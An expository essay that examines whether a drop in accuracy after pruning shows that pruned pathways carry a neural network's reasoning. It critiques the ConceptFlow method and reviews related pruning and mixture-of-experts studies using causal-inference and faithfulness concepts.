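# Does a loss of accuracy after pruning show that the pruned pathways carry a model's reasoning?

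## What is claimed when pathways are said to carry a model's reasoning

Interpretability research studies what trained neural networks have learned and how they arrive at their outputs. Some methods find pathways inside a network, which are chains or sets of connected parts that lead from the input towards the output. Researchers often argue that these pathways are the network's reasoning because pruning them, which means cutting their connections, makes the network less accurate.

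*ConceptFlow* (2025), which presents a method for explaining image networks, interprets a fall in accuracy after pruning as damage to the ability to "reason semantically". Pruning is an experiment, and its result is evidence about causes. But the conclusion that the pruned pathways carry the model's reasoning could mean any of six claims, which differ greatly in strength, and the experiment directly supports only one of them.

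### How researchers take a network apart

A neural network consists of many units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight (a number set during training), adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the unit's activation on that input. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of earlier layers as its input. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, the weights form small grids called filters. A filter slides across the image and responds wherever a certain pattern appears, such as an edge in the early layers or something more complex in the later ones.

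Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its input. Attention heads and MLP blocks read from this stream and add their results back into it. The heads move information from one token's position to another's, while the MLP blocks, which are small layered networks of their own, transform the information at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer ℓ as a sum, leaving out some rescaling steps:

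$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here h₀ encodes the input, and the other terms are what each layer's heads and MLP block have added. Deleting one head removes its contribution from the sum. This alters the input to every later component, so the later terms change too, and any fall in accuracy reflects both the missing contribution and these later changes.

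A circuit is a set of pathways that researchers claim produces one behaviour. They represent it as a subgraph of the network, whose nodes are parts such as filters, attention heads or single units and whose edges are the connections between them.

Researchers test such a claim by interfering with the parts. In ablation they replace the activity of chosen parts with an uninformative value, often zero or the average over many inputs, and watch the output. In patching they replace an activation with the value it takes on a different input. Pruning sets the weights of connections to zero. Since a connection with zero weight passes on nothing but zeros, pruning is ablation with zero as the replacement value. Barez and colleagues give one formula for the whole family. The effect of interfering with a set of parts S on an input x is

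$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S\leftarrow \tilde h]}))$$

where f is the network, h̃ is the replacement value and M is some measure of performance.

The choice of M affects how much loss pruning appears to cause. Accuracy, the share of correct answers, has to be compared with the chance level, which is the score expected from guessing. Chance is 50% on a yes-or-no question with balanced cases and 10% with ten equally common classes, so a fall to 50% is a total loss in the first task but only a partial loss in the second. The logit difference is a finer measure. A network gives each possible answer a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is the right answer's lead over a wrong one. If pruning shrinks that lead from 4 to 1 on every input, accuracy stays the same even though the network's confidence in the right answer has fallen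 considerably.

### Six claims

| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Association | A measured property of the pathways varies with the model's accuracy | Measurements on the untouched network |
| Importance | Removing the pathways lowers accuracy | An ablation, with its replacement value, task and measure stated |
| Selectivity | Removing them does more harm than removing comparable parts, and more to this task than to others | The same ablation on control sets and on other tasks |
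| Sufficiency | The pathways alone reproduce the model's behaviour on the task | A run with everything outside the pathways ablated |
| Content | The pathways carry the particular intermediate values that the explanation names | Patches between inputs, with the outcome predicted beforehand |
| Identity | The pathways are the process by which the model reaches its answer, with nothing essential left out | Support for the causal claims above, and grounds for excluding rival explanations |

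A control set, in the third row, is a set of parts outside the pathways, matched to them in number and kind.

A hypothetical network shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false. The network takes two whole numbers from 0 to 9 and outputs whether their sum is at least 10. It has sixty hidden units, and its output stage receives their values as well as the first number directly. It scores 98% on a balanced test set. A method picks out a pathway through six of the hidden units, which are said to add the two numbers.

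Suppose the network is nearly always right on inputs that excite the six units strongly, and makes most of its errors on the rest. This supports only an association claim, since easy inputs might both excite the units and allow the network to answer by some other route. If a researcher then prunes the six units and accuracy drops to 71%, easy inputs cannot explain the drop, because the inputs have not changed. The importance claim therefore holds. The network has lost 27 of the 48 points by which it beat guessing, so something else in it still accounts for the other 21.

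To test whether pruning any six units would lower accuracy as much, the researcher prunes random sets of six from the other 54, and accuracy falls by 3 points on average. On the network's second task, identifying the larger of the two numbers, pruning the pathway lowers accuracy by only 2 points. This supports selectivity. To test sufficiency, she ablates the 54 other hidden units, and the network still scores 93%. Neither importance nor sufficiency implies the other. For example, if a spare group of units did the same work, the network could do the task with the six alone and also without them.

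None of this shows that the six units add the two numbers. The output stage also receives the first number directly, over a link that the sufficiency run left open. The units might therefore hold ten minus the second number, and the output stage might check whether the first number is at least that large. The answers would be the same on every input, and so might every pruning result. Patching in activations from another input can distinguish the two possibilities. On the input (3, 4), the network's answer is no. The researcher replaces the six units' activations with those they take on (8, 6). If the units hold the total, the output stage now receives 14 and the answer becomes yes. If they hold ten minus the second number, the output stage receives 4, which is more than the 3 it still receives directly, and the answer stays no. Causal abstraction is the formal theory of tests of this kind.

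Even a series of successful patches would not fully support the identity claim, because the six units alone score 93%, not 98%. If the missing cases are all totals of 9 and 10, the network handles those close cases elsewhere, and the pathway is most of the process but not all of it. Such gaps are normal. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour, though they cite no source for the range.

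### Where pruning stands on Pearl's ladder

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist whose work underlies much of modern causal inference, sorts causal questions into three levels. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply these levels to neural networks in *Position*, a paper that argues for stating interpretability claims in causal terms. Questions at the lowest level are about observation, such as whether A goes along with B. Those at the second level are about intervention, such as whether changing A changes B. Those at the highest level are counterfactual, such as what would have happened in a particular case had A been different. Evidence from one level does not by itself support a claim at a higher level.

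For the adding network, an observer asks whether strong activity in the six units goes with correct answers, which means comparing p(y | h), the distribution of outputs y given an observed activation h, with p(y). At the middle level, an experimenter asks about p(y | do(h := h̃)), where "do" means that the experimenter sets the activation to h̃ rather than waiting for it to occur. Joshi and colleagues place ablation, patching and edits to a model's weights at this level, and pruning belongs there too.

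A researcher who prunes pathways and sees accuracy fall has shown that accuracy depends causally on those pathways, under that kind of pruning and on those inputs. The warning that correlation is not causation therefore does not apply. The open question is whether those pathways are how the model reaches its answer.

Joshi and colleagues call it a rung mismatch when a claim requires a higher level of evidence than the researcher has, and an identification gap when the evidence is at the right level but doesn't single out one explanation. In the second case, the explanation is not identifiable, meaning that several explanations fit the experiments performed and the researcher can report at most the whole set. Before the patch, "adds the numbers" and "subtracts the second from ten" formed such a set, and more pruning of the same six units would not have distinguished between them.

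The top level is harder to apply to a network than it looks. Counterfactual reasoning in Pearl's sense means inferring the hidden circumstances that produced the observed case, changing the thing in question, and working out the result with those circumstances held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary patching performs only the change, and that most "counterfactual" claims in interpretability are really claims about interventions. But a network that runs without randomness has no hidden circumstances. A researcher can send (3, 4) through the same weights again with only six units set to zero, and the result comes very close to a counterfactual answer about those units on that input. Joshi and colleagues list the question of when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers as an open problem. The rerun still cannot supply a counterfactual in the explanation's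 own terms. "Had the network computed a total of 14, it would have said yes" presupposes that some activation in the network is the total. In any case, a fall in accuracy averaged over a test set supports only a claim at the middle level, about interventions.

Papers also use "necessary" in different senses. Barez and colleagues call a circuit causally necessary if ablating it degrades the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as a counterfactual claim that average ablation results do not establish. "Importance" is a safer word than "necessity" for what pruning shows.

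### Faithfulness and the faithfulness score

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes the process the model actually uses. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes this from plausibility, the degree to which an explanation convinces people. A system that learns from human-written explanations can produce highly plausible ones with no guarantee that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing account of how the model reached it. If the account is wrong about the model, its persuasiveness makes matters worse. Tidy pathway labels such as "wheel" or "total" can mislead in the same way, because they make an explanation more convincing without being evidence that it is faithful.

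Circuit researchers also use "faithfulness" for a score that measures how closely a circuit on its own reproduces the full model's output. One simple version, which Barez and colleagues list as a sufficiency score, compares outputs by dividing the performance of the isolated circuit by that of the whole network. The six units score 93/98, or 0.95. It is also reasonable to subtract the chance level of 50 from both figures first, which gives 0.90.

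Inferring faithfulness from such a score requires what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They found that much of the literature relies on this assumption, and they describe it without defending it. The adding network is a counterexample, since a network that adds and one that subtracts from ten agree on all hundred possible inputs. A high score therefore doesn't establish that the isolated circuit uses the same process as the model, though a circuit with a low score cannot be the whole of what the model does, because it gives different answers.

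Jacovi and Goldberg were writing about explanations of language models, mostly ones that rank parts of the input, but their discussion of erasure also applies to pruning. In an erasure test, researchers delete the input words that an explanation ranks highest and expect the model's decision to change. Pruning pathways is much the same test applied inside the network. Erasure relies on the assumption that the parts contribute independently of one another, which Jacovi and Goldberg expressly decline to endorse. This is a strong assumption to make inside a network, where parts may be redundant or useful only in combination.

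Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against using gold labels, the answers that humans have marked as correct, to evaluate faithfulness, because an explanation has to cover a model's mistakes as well as its successes. Accuracy is measured against gold labels. If pruning a pathway corrects one of the adding network's few wrong answers, accuracy rises even though the pathway mattered to the original answer. Counting how often the pruned network's answers differ from the original network's avoids this problem and takes no extra work.

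They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies, so some input will always expose a difference between it and the model. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose asking how faithful an explanation is for particular models and tasks, or within particular regions of the input space. An identity claim is best read the same way, with "nothing essential left out" applying to a stated range of inputs. Even as a matter of degree, faithfulness concerns the process, so a score of 0.95 does not measure it.

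### How published claims compare with their evidence

Joshi and colleagues state what the evidence from each common method supports. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. Its success shows that the property can be decoded there, but not that the network uses it. Steering, which adds a chosen vector to the activations, shows that a researcher can control a behaviour. It does not show that the network represents the corresponding concept as a variable of its own. Ablating a circuit shows that this ablation changes behaviour on the prompts tested. To call it "the" circuit, a researcher would also have to rule out other subgraphs that might do the same.

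They then tried to measure how often published wording goes further than this. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, extracted 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and compared the level each claim's method reached with the level its wording suggested. They counted verbs such as "encodes" and "computes", and the phrase "the circuit", as counterfactual. In 53.5% of the 185 claims that could be scored, the wording suggested a higher level than the method reached. The average rate among the 16 papers on circuit discovery was 64%, the highest for any type of paper.

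These figures are uncertain, as Joshi and colleagues explain at length. They did not select the papers at random. The overall rate drops to 47.0% if claims that overreach only by using a conventional phrase are counted as harmless, and it was 41.9% when the same language model repeated the ratings through an automated procedure. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, agreed only moderately on the level of the wording (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), below the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set in advance. The study also counted hedged claims at full strength. It therefore measures what a hasty reader might take from a paper, and a high rate does not mean that the findings are wrong.

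The coding also fits poorly with the rest of the paper. It scores "the circuit" as one level too high for patching evidence, but according to an appendix, uniqueness depends on whether alternatives have been excluded, not on levels. The appendix's account is the better one for pruning results.

Lin and Liu (2026), in a separate paper also labelled *Position*, make a similar complaint, drawing on econometrics. An economist who claims that a policy caused an outcome has to state the assumptions under which the data identify that cause. Lin and Liu find that interpretability papers tend to offer a validation score instead, such as a faithfulness score or the size of an ablation effect. The score measures what changed when the researchers intervened, but doesn't explain why that change points to this mechanism and no other. For patching, they name three assumptions that usually go unstated: the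 chosen parts account for all the causal routes to the behaviour, the intervention does not activate parallel circuits that are normally inactive, and the measure captures the behaviour of interest. All three apply unchanged to pruning.

Their evidence comes from two audits. In the first, a single coder reviewed ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations down into more readable features), causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some in passing. The coder found no test in any of the papers that could have falsified its causal claim. Five papers treated a validation score as causal support without separating it from identification, and three more did so with caveats. The other two, which separated validation from identification, were both about how validation criteria fail.

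In the second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers. Again, neither found a dedicated section. Either 19 or 26 papers put a score in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' frequent disagreements. Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.26 for whether a paper discloses its assumptions and 0.43 for whether it substitutes a score for them. A further recoding agreed even less with the settled labels, at 0.08 and 0.25 respectively.

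Lin and Liu acknowledge most of the likely objections to their counts. They picked the ten papers by hand, so the counts don't measure how common the practice is. The exact numbers depend on the coding rules, and the coders of the 30 papers saw only titles, abstracts, venues, years and research strands. Lin and Liu still treat the 0 out of 30 as their firmest result, but it cannot be, because an abstract is unlikely to show whether the paper has a section on assumptions. The 0 out of 10 deserves more weight, despite the small sample, because it rests on searches of the main text.

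They hold that a causal claim is logically incomplete without stated assumptions, so their case does not depend on the counts. The comparison with economics needs a qualification, however. Economists mostly need identification assumptions because they cannot run the experiment, whereas someone who prunes a network has run it and can repeat it on any input. The claim that pruning these six units lowers the adding network's accuracy by 27 points on this test set requires none of the three assumptions. The assumptions become necessary when researchers go on to claim that the six units are how the network adds, and a reader can then fairly ask which ones they have tested.

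## Checking how the pathways were found: a worked example

A pruning result is evidence about the connections the researcher cut, so the conclusions it supports depend on how the researcher picked them. *ConceptFlow* is easy to check because it describes each step from the input image to the pruned network and uses small networks.

Both networks are convolutional. One has three layers and classifies handwritten digits as even or odd, with 99.6% accuracy. The other has five layers and classifies animals as carnivores or herbivores, with 83.9% accuracy. Each layer has 64 filters, except the last, which has 128. The researchers also labelled the images with concepts. The 21 digit concepts range from strokes and local shapes, such as "cornered shape", to the identity of the digit. The 49 animal concepts range from colours and textures, through body parts, physical traits and habits, to the kind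 of animal.

### From an image to a pathway

The method begins by scoring every filter on every concept. A visualisation tool called the Neural Network Scanner draws a "learning image" for each filter, which shows the pattern that the filter has learned. The researchers overlay this picture on an input image and run the combination through the whole network. They divide the last layer's output into P patches and compare each patch with a learned vector for each concept. Filter m in layer l then gets the following score, called its concept attention, for concept i:

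$$(a_l^m)_i = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\left[\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)\right]_{pi}$$

Q holds one vector per patch, K holds one vector per concept, and d is the number of entries in each vector. The softmax turns each patch's comparisons into values that add up to 1, so a filter's scores on one image also add up to 1.

Repeating this over S images gives each filter a list of S scores for each concept. The researchers compare the lists of filters in adjacent layers using Spearman's rank correlation. This replaces the scores in each list with their ranks and computes

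$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_s d_s^2}{S(S^2-1)}$$

where d_s is the difference between the two ranks of image s. The result is 1 if both lists put the images in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. ConceptFlow ignores the sign. If the size of the correlation between concept i at one filter and concept j at a filter in the next layer reaches a threshold τ, the method records a flow from i to j, and the two filters are joined by a conceptual pathway. Only the k highest-scoring concepts of each filter count, and a concept cannot flow to itself.

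On images of the digit 7, for example, "vertical stroke" and "curve" flow to "cornered shape", which flows to "digit 7". The researchers compare this with how people recognise digits.

To prune a pathway, they set the weight between its two filters (a grid of nine numbers in these networks) to zero. Lowering τ lets more pairs of filters qualify, so they prune more pathways.

### Correlation through a shared image

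The correlation between two filters does not include the weight connecting them. Both lists of scores come from the same S images, so the scores can rise and fall together because of the images alone. An image of a 7 is likely to produce a high score for "cornered shape" at one filter and a high score for "digit 7" at another, even if the second filter receives almost no input from the first.

A simple model, which is not in ConceptFlow, shows how large this effect can be. Let z(s) measure how much image s looks like a 7, and let the two lists be

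$$b_A(s) = \alpha z(s) + e_A(s), \qquad b_B(s) = \beta z(s) + e_B(s)$$

where α and β are positive and the e terms are independent noise. If z accounts for a share r_A of the variance in the first list and r_B in the second, the ordinary correlation between them is √(r_A r_B). With 90% in both, the correlation is 0.9 (and the rank correlation about 0.89 if everything is normally distributed). This holds for any weight between the filters, including zero.

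Neuroscientists call this the common input problem. *Differential Covariance* (2017) tested correlation methods on simulated neurons with known connections and found that they reported false connections between neighbouring neurons that received the same input. *A Tutorial Review of Functional Connectivity Analysis Methods and Their Interpretational Pitfalls* simulates two unconnected signals that receive input from a third, with delays of one and two time steps. The two signals share a clear rhythm at 40 Hz, most of which disappears after adjusting for the third signal. Filters in successive layers are a similar case, because a common source that reaches one filter before the other can make it look as if the first is passing information to the second.

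ConceptFlow is especially prone to this problem because it measures nothing at the filter itself. It computes the attention scores for a first-layer filter and a second-layer filter at the end of the network, from two versions of one image that differ only in the overlay. The paper's checks confirm that the scores change with the image. Brightening the corner of a 7 raises the scores for "cornered shape" and "digit 7", and masking a seal lowers the score for "seal". Both checks changed the image but not the connections, so neither tests whether one filter passes a concept to another.

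Two other choices add to the number of flows. Because a filter's scores add up to 1, a rise in one concept's score lowers others, which produces negative correlations even among unrelated concepts. ConceptFlow counts these as flows because it ignores the sign. Yet its stated reason for using correlation is that concept B should appear when concept A is strong and not when A is weak, which would justify counting only positive correlations.

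The directions of the flows are also less informative than they sound. "Forward" means from a lower-level concept to a higher-level one, and "backward" means the reverse, although computation always runs from the earlier layer to the later one. Pathways with both kinds of flow were the most common. The researchers suggest that low- and high-level concepts interact in both directions to refine features. However, we would expect the same pattern without any interaction, because both filters process the same image. If "vertical stroke" and "digit 7" both depend on the image at both filters, they will correlate whichever filter comes first.

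Scoring pairs of filters within the same layer is an easy way to find out how much of the correlation comes from the image. Such filters cannot pass anything to each other in a feedforward network, so ConceptFlow's score for each pair measures the correlation that shared input produces on its own. If the scores within a layer are as high as those between layers, the threshold is not detecting transmission. One could also score each image without an overlay, subtract that result from both filters' scores, and correlate what remains.

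### A guarantee of faithfulness

ConceptFlow claims to prove that its concept transitions are faithful. It divides each row of correlations by the row's total and calls the resulting numbers transition probabilities, T. A transition is faithful, on this account, if the filters at its two ends have activated and learned the concepts involved. The formal statement is

$$T_{ij} \ge \tau_{\mathrm{eff}} \;\Rightarrow\; i \in K_l^m \ \text{and}\ j \in K_{l+1}^n$$

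where τ_eff is a small positive number and the K sets contain each filter's k highest-scoring concepts.

This is true by construction. The method computes correlations only for the top k concepts and gives every other pair a negligible constant, so any entry above τ_eff has to come from the top k. The implication would hold in any network, even an untrained one with random weights or one whose concept names had been shuffled, so it cannot distinguish a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one. The selection is also not strict, since k in the pruning experiments is 15 of the 21 digit concepts and 25 of the 49 animal concepts.

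The paper's claim that the transitions form a Markov process has the same weakness. The claim means that the concepts at one filter depend only on those at a single filter in the previous layer. That describes how the researchers multiply their matrices, but in the network, a second-layer filter takes input from all 64 filters in the first layer.

The pathways may still be right, but this leaves the pruning experiment as the main evidence for them, and a plausible story cannot replace it. When "quadrupedal" turned up in the pathways for seals, the researchers explained that seals have four limbs and often adopt postures like those of land animals. That may be true, but an odd result that can be explained this easily does little to test whether the pathways are right.

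### The pruning results

The researchers compared pruning the conceptual pathways with pruning the other connections and with magnitude pruning, which removes the connections with the smallest weights first. The accuracies are approximate because most come from graphs.

| Network | Digits: even or odd | Animals: carnivore or herbivore |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 99.6% | 83.9% |
| Pathways pruned | About 50% near a pruning ratio of 30% | As low as 40% |
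| Other connections pruned | About 60% after removal of nearly 95% | About 60% |
| Smallest weights pruned | A more gradual decline | About 60% |

In the digit experiment, cutting these connections took the network from near-perfect performance to chance, which supports the claim that they are important. The paper's conclusion describes only a "strong correlation" between pathways and performance, but the experiment supports a stronger claim because the researchers intervened by cutting the connections.

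At moderate pruning ratios, removing low-correlation connections harmed the network much less than removing high-correlation ones. This adds some support for selectivity, because it shows that the correlation score helps identify which connections matter, at least in this network.

But this explanation doesn't easily account for when accuracy fell. Pruning starts with a high τ, so it first removes the pathways with the strongest correlations, which should be the clearest cases of one concept leading to another. Removing them barely reduced accuracy. Accuracy collapsed only after the researchers lowered τ and pruned many weaker pathways as well. They propose that the early pathways had redundant backups carrying similar meanings. It is equally possible that the strongest correlations mark filters that respond to the same thing in the image, with little information passing between them. Pruning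 in bands would help to distinguish these two possibilities. A test could remove only the connections with correlations between, say, 0.6 and 0.7, and leave the stronger ones intact. If removing a weak band alone causes the collapse, the strongest pathways played little part in it.

The steepness of the collapse is not evidence of lost meaning either, since accuracy also fell steeply in two experiments that did not choose connections by concept. Saikumar and Varghese (2025), in *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning*, pruned the smallest weights of a ten-class image network without retraining it. Accuracy was 79% with 70% of the weights removed, 54% with 80% removed and 12% with 90% removed. Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, found a similar drop on handwritten digits, but only after removing a much larger share of the connections, because they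 retrained the network as they pruned.

ConceptFlow also reports an average accuracy drop per pruned pathway and uses it to compare types of pathway. This average treats each pathway's contribution as separate, which is inconsistent with the curve. Removing the first pathways barely lowers accuracy and removing the later ones causes nearly all of the drop, so the effect of removing a pathway depends on which ones have already been removed.

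### What 60% says about sufficiency

The 60% accuracy left on the digit task is also evidence about whether the pathways could do the task alone, because the remaining network consists mostly of conceptual pathways. ConceptFlow treats the figure as a sign of how well the network tolerates the loss of its other connections.

Even and odd digits are about equally common, so the intact network beats guessing by 49.6 points and the reduced network by about 10. The pathways therefore retain roughly a fifth of what the network had learned about the task, though ConceptFlow does not include this calculation. This result is poor support for the claim that the pathways are sufficient, even allowing for the harm that such heavy pruning does by itself.

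How much the result counts against sufficiency depends on the pruning ratio, which the paper does not define. The layer sizes imply 64 × 64 connections between the first two layers and 64 × 128 between the second and third, or 12,288 in all. If the ratio is a share of all connections, removing 95% leaves only the 600 or so with the highest correlations, and it would not be surprising if so few could not do the task. But the wording "nearly 95% of such connections" suggests that the ratio is a share of the non-pathway connections. If, for example, 30% of all connections are pathways, removing 95% of the rest would leave all 3,686 pathways and about 430 other connections, a third of the network. The result would then count much more heavily against sufficiency.

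The definition of the pruning ratio also affects the main comparison. If each curve uses its own group as the denominator, the same ratio can mean very different numbers of deleted connections, and one curve may be steeper only because its group is larger.

### A constant answer on the animal task

ConceptFlow emphasizes the animal result most, where pruning the pathways reduced accuracy to 40%. It describes this as "even worse than random guessing" and infers that the pruning disrupted essential semantic structures. The arithmetic below, which is not in the paper, suggests a simpler possible explanation.

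The two classes are split about 6:4. Suppose a pruned network ignores its input and gives the majority answer with probability q. Its expected accuracy is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

which is 60% if it always gives the majority answer and 40% if it always gives the minority answer. A network that has stopped responding to the image altogether can therefore land on either figure. The other two pruning methods ended near 60% and pathway pruning went as low as 40%. All three might have produced the same failure, with the output stuck on one class in two cases and on the other class in the third.

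The digit task could not have revealed this difference. With equal classes, a constant answer scores 50% whichever class it favours.

This happened in a network that Saikumar and Varghese pruned to 90% sparsity, which put over 99.4% of its inputs into a single class. Resetting its normalisation statistics, without changing any weights, raised accuracy from 12% to 49%. The class a broken network predicts may depend on little more than the constant terms left in its final layers.

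An accuracy of 40% could also mean something more interesting. The table compares possible outcomes on 1,000 hypothetical images, 600 of them in the majority class.

| Pruned network | Right on majority class | Right on minority class | Accuracy | Average of the two class rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the majority answer | 600 of 600 | 0 of 400 | 60% | 50% |
| Always gives the minority answer | 0 of 600 | 400 of 400 | 40% | 50% |
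| Tends to be wrong on both classes | 240 of 600 | 160 of 400 | 40% | 40% |

Only the network in the last row is truly worse than guessing. Its answers still depend on the image but tend to be wrong, which would suggest that pruning had reversed some signal inside the network. A confusion matrix, which counts how often each true class gets each answer, would show which case occurred.

Without labels, a researcher can use the prediction entropy that Pesce and colleagues report:

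$$PE = -\sum_i f_i \log f_i$$

Here f_i is the share of inputs that the network assigns to class i. With natural logarithms, a network that splits its answers 6:4 between two classes has an entropy of 0.67, and one that always gives the same answer has an entropy of 0. Entropy can reveal a constant answer but does not show whether varied answers are correct, so the confusion matrix is still useful.

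Apart from the 40% figure, the animal task offers little support for the pathways. ConceptFlow acknowledges that pruning them did not cause the largest drop in accuracy on that task. The advantage they showed on digits did not clearly carry over to animals.

### Two lenient comparisons

On the digit task, pathway pruning did more harm than magnitude pruning, but this doesn't show that the method found anything special, because almost any other choice of connections might have done the same. Engineers use magnitude pruning to compress networks because small weights tend to matter least. Saikumar and Varghese found that random pruning severely reduced accuracy compared with magnitude pruning. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) reports the same ordering for two trained medical-image networks pruned without retraining. Their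 performance collapsed only at high sparsity with magnitude pruning, but fell rapidly even at low sparsity with random pruning.

The non-pathway connections are also a lenient comparison, because they have the lowest correlations. ConceptFlow in effect compares the top of its ranking with the bottom. It does not include a random set of connections, which would show whether the top-ranked connections are unusually important or the bottom-ranked ones are unusually dispensable.

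A control set should also match the pathways in weight size and position. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) does this by sorting the weights of each matrix into ten bins by absolute size, counting the targeted weights in each bin, and drawing the same number of other weights at random from that bin. This works well for 1,000 weights in a large language model. In ConceptFlow's digit network, heavy pruning could remove most of a layer, or most of its large weights, and leave too few to draw from. The researchers would then have to compare the sets at a lower pruning ratio, where accuracy barely changes, so they would need a finer measure such as the logit difference.

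### One threshold for every layer

Where the pruned connections lie matters because ConceptFlow applies the same τ to every layer. If correlations are generally higher between some layers than others, most of the pruned connections will be there. In the digit network, a pruning ratio of 30% removes 3,686 connections. In the extreme case, all of them could be among the 4,096 connections between the first and second layers. Every path from the image to the answer passes through those connections, so removing nine-tenths of them would make the network fail regardless of what they carried.

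*Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) found that using one magnitude threshold for a whole network acted much like pruning the last layer alone, because most of the smallest weights were there. This threshold also made the network appear more tolerant of pruning than other schemes did. ConceptFlow's magnitude pruning, which the main text describes as covering all layers, could have made its model appear more tolerant for the same reason.

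Biswas (2026), in *Input-Layer Starvation*, shows how much damage pruning a few weights can do. He pruned 80% of the weights in each layer of a small convolutional network that detects attacks on internet-connected devices, and then retrained what remained. The first layer had only 192 weights, 0.7% of those available for pruning. After pruning it had 38, and 46% of its filters had lost every input. The network's F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms, fell from 0.542 to 0.271 when averaged over the 34 classes. When Biswas spared the 192 weights and pruned everything else as before, the score fell by only 0.013. The large loss came from cutting off nearly half of the first layer's filters from the input, but someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that the deleted weights held a great deal of knowledge about attacks.

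The same experiment shows why several training runs are needed. Biswas trained five networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. The weights that survived pruning overlapped by only about 12% between runs, so the five networks that agreed were really different. Results also varied far more between runs when pruning left few weights in the first layer than when it spared that layer. ConceptFlow's main text describes one network per task and gives no spread across runs. When accuracy collapses abruptly, a small difference between two training runs could move the collapse to quite a different pruning ratio.

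To settle whether the pathways are selectively important, the researchers would need to add the following to their curves:

- the number of connections removed between each pair of layers, and the number of filters left with no input
- at least twenty matched random sets at each pruning ratio, with the full range of results
- a confusion matrix at each ratio, for every pruning method
- the whole comparison repeated on at least five trained networks.

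The numbers twenty and five are judgement calls, and noisier results would require larger ones. These runs all take little compute on networks this small. Even a clear result would establish only selectivity.

### Whether observed statistics predict the effect of removal

ConceptFlow uses an observed statistic to choose connections and then intervenes on them. This assumes that the statistic is a good guide to the effects of intervening. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested a version of this assumption in mixture-of-experts language models.

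A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. The layer's output is

$$y_t = \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} g_i(x_t)\,E_i(x_t)$$

where E_i is an expert and g_i is the weight that the router gives it. People who want to shrink such models often rank the experts by statistics gathered while the model runs and remove those at the bottom. Engmann and colleagues examined four of these statistics: how often the router selects an expert, the average size of the expert's output, how much that output varies, and the average weight it receives when selected.

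They used three models, OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, in which the router selects between four and eight of the 60 to 64 experts in each layer for each token. They tested the four statistics at five layers of each model, for a total of 60 combinations. For each combination, they took 200 positions in a text. At each position, they removed the selected expert that ranked highest on the statistic and measured the increase in the model's prediction error, then did the same for the selected expert that ranked lowest. If the statistic is a good guide, removing the highest-ranked expert should increase the error more.

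None of the 60 combinations passed Engmann and colleagues' test for a reliable effect. They expressed the difference in harm as Cohen's d, the average difference divided by its standard deviation, and every value was below 0.23. (The abstract on the conference website gives a ceiling of 0.17, but the full paper's tables include a value of 0.222.) As a control, they ranked the experts by the weight the router gave them on the particular token. This produced one significant result, a d of 0.231 at OLMoE's last layer.

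The tables look more like evidence of a weak relationship than of none. Engmann and colleagues describe the signs of the effects as inconsistent, as they would be if there were no effect, but by a count of their tables, 44 of the 60 effects are positive, when chance would give about 30. For the size of an expert's output, 14 of 15 are positive, with an average d of about 0.06. Results from the same model and layer are not independent, so a simple coin-toss calculation would overstate the evidence.

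Their test had little chance of detecting a weak relationship. With 200 positions and a correction for 20 comparisons per model, a result is significant only if d is at least about 0.22. If the true value were 0.1, the test would detect it only about one time in twenty. The control shows only that the test can detect an effect of about 0.23, although Engmann and colleagues say it rules out a lack of statistical power. Elsewhere they are more careful, saying that their intervals are wide and that the effects need not be zero.

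Engmann and colleagues also judged the control more leniently than the statistics it was meant to help interpret. They required two significance tests to agree. The strongest of the 60 results, for the variability of experts' outputs in Qwen's last layer, passed the first test at p = 0.002, but they dismissed it as noise because the second test gave p = 0.036. The control passed the first test at p = 0.0013 and got p = 0.019 on the second, which misses its own corrected threshold of 0.01. Both results pass the second test at a threshold of 0.05 and fail it at their corrected thresholds, so neither standard supports the sharp contrast between them that the paper relies on heavily.

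A separate experiment helps explain why the effects are so small. In OLMoE, Engmann and colleagues removed up to seven of the eight experts selected for a token, starting with those with the highest weights. In the first ten layers they tested, this never raised the average error by more than 0.083 nats, which means the correct next token kept about 92% of its former probability. In the last layer, the error rose by 0.431 nats, which reduced that probability to about 65% of its former value. Even there, the median increase was below 0.02 nats, so most of the harm fell on a minority of tokens. When nearly every removal is harmless, no ranking of the experts can predict much, and a compression method can succeed without identifying which experts are dispensable.

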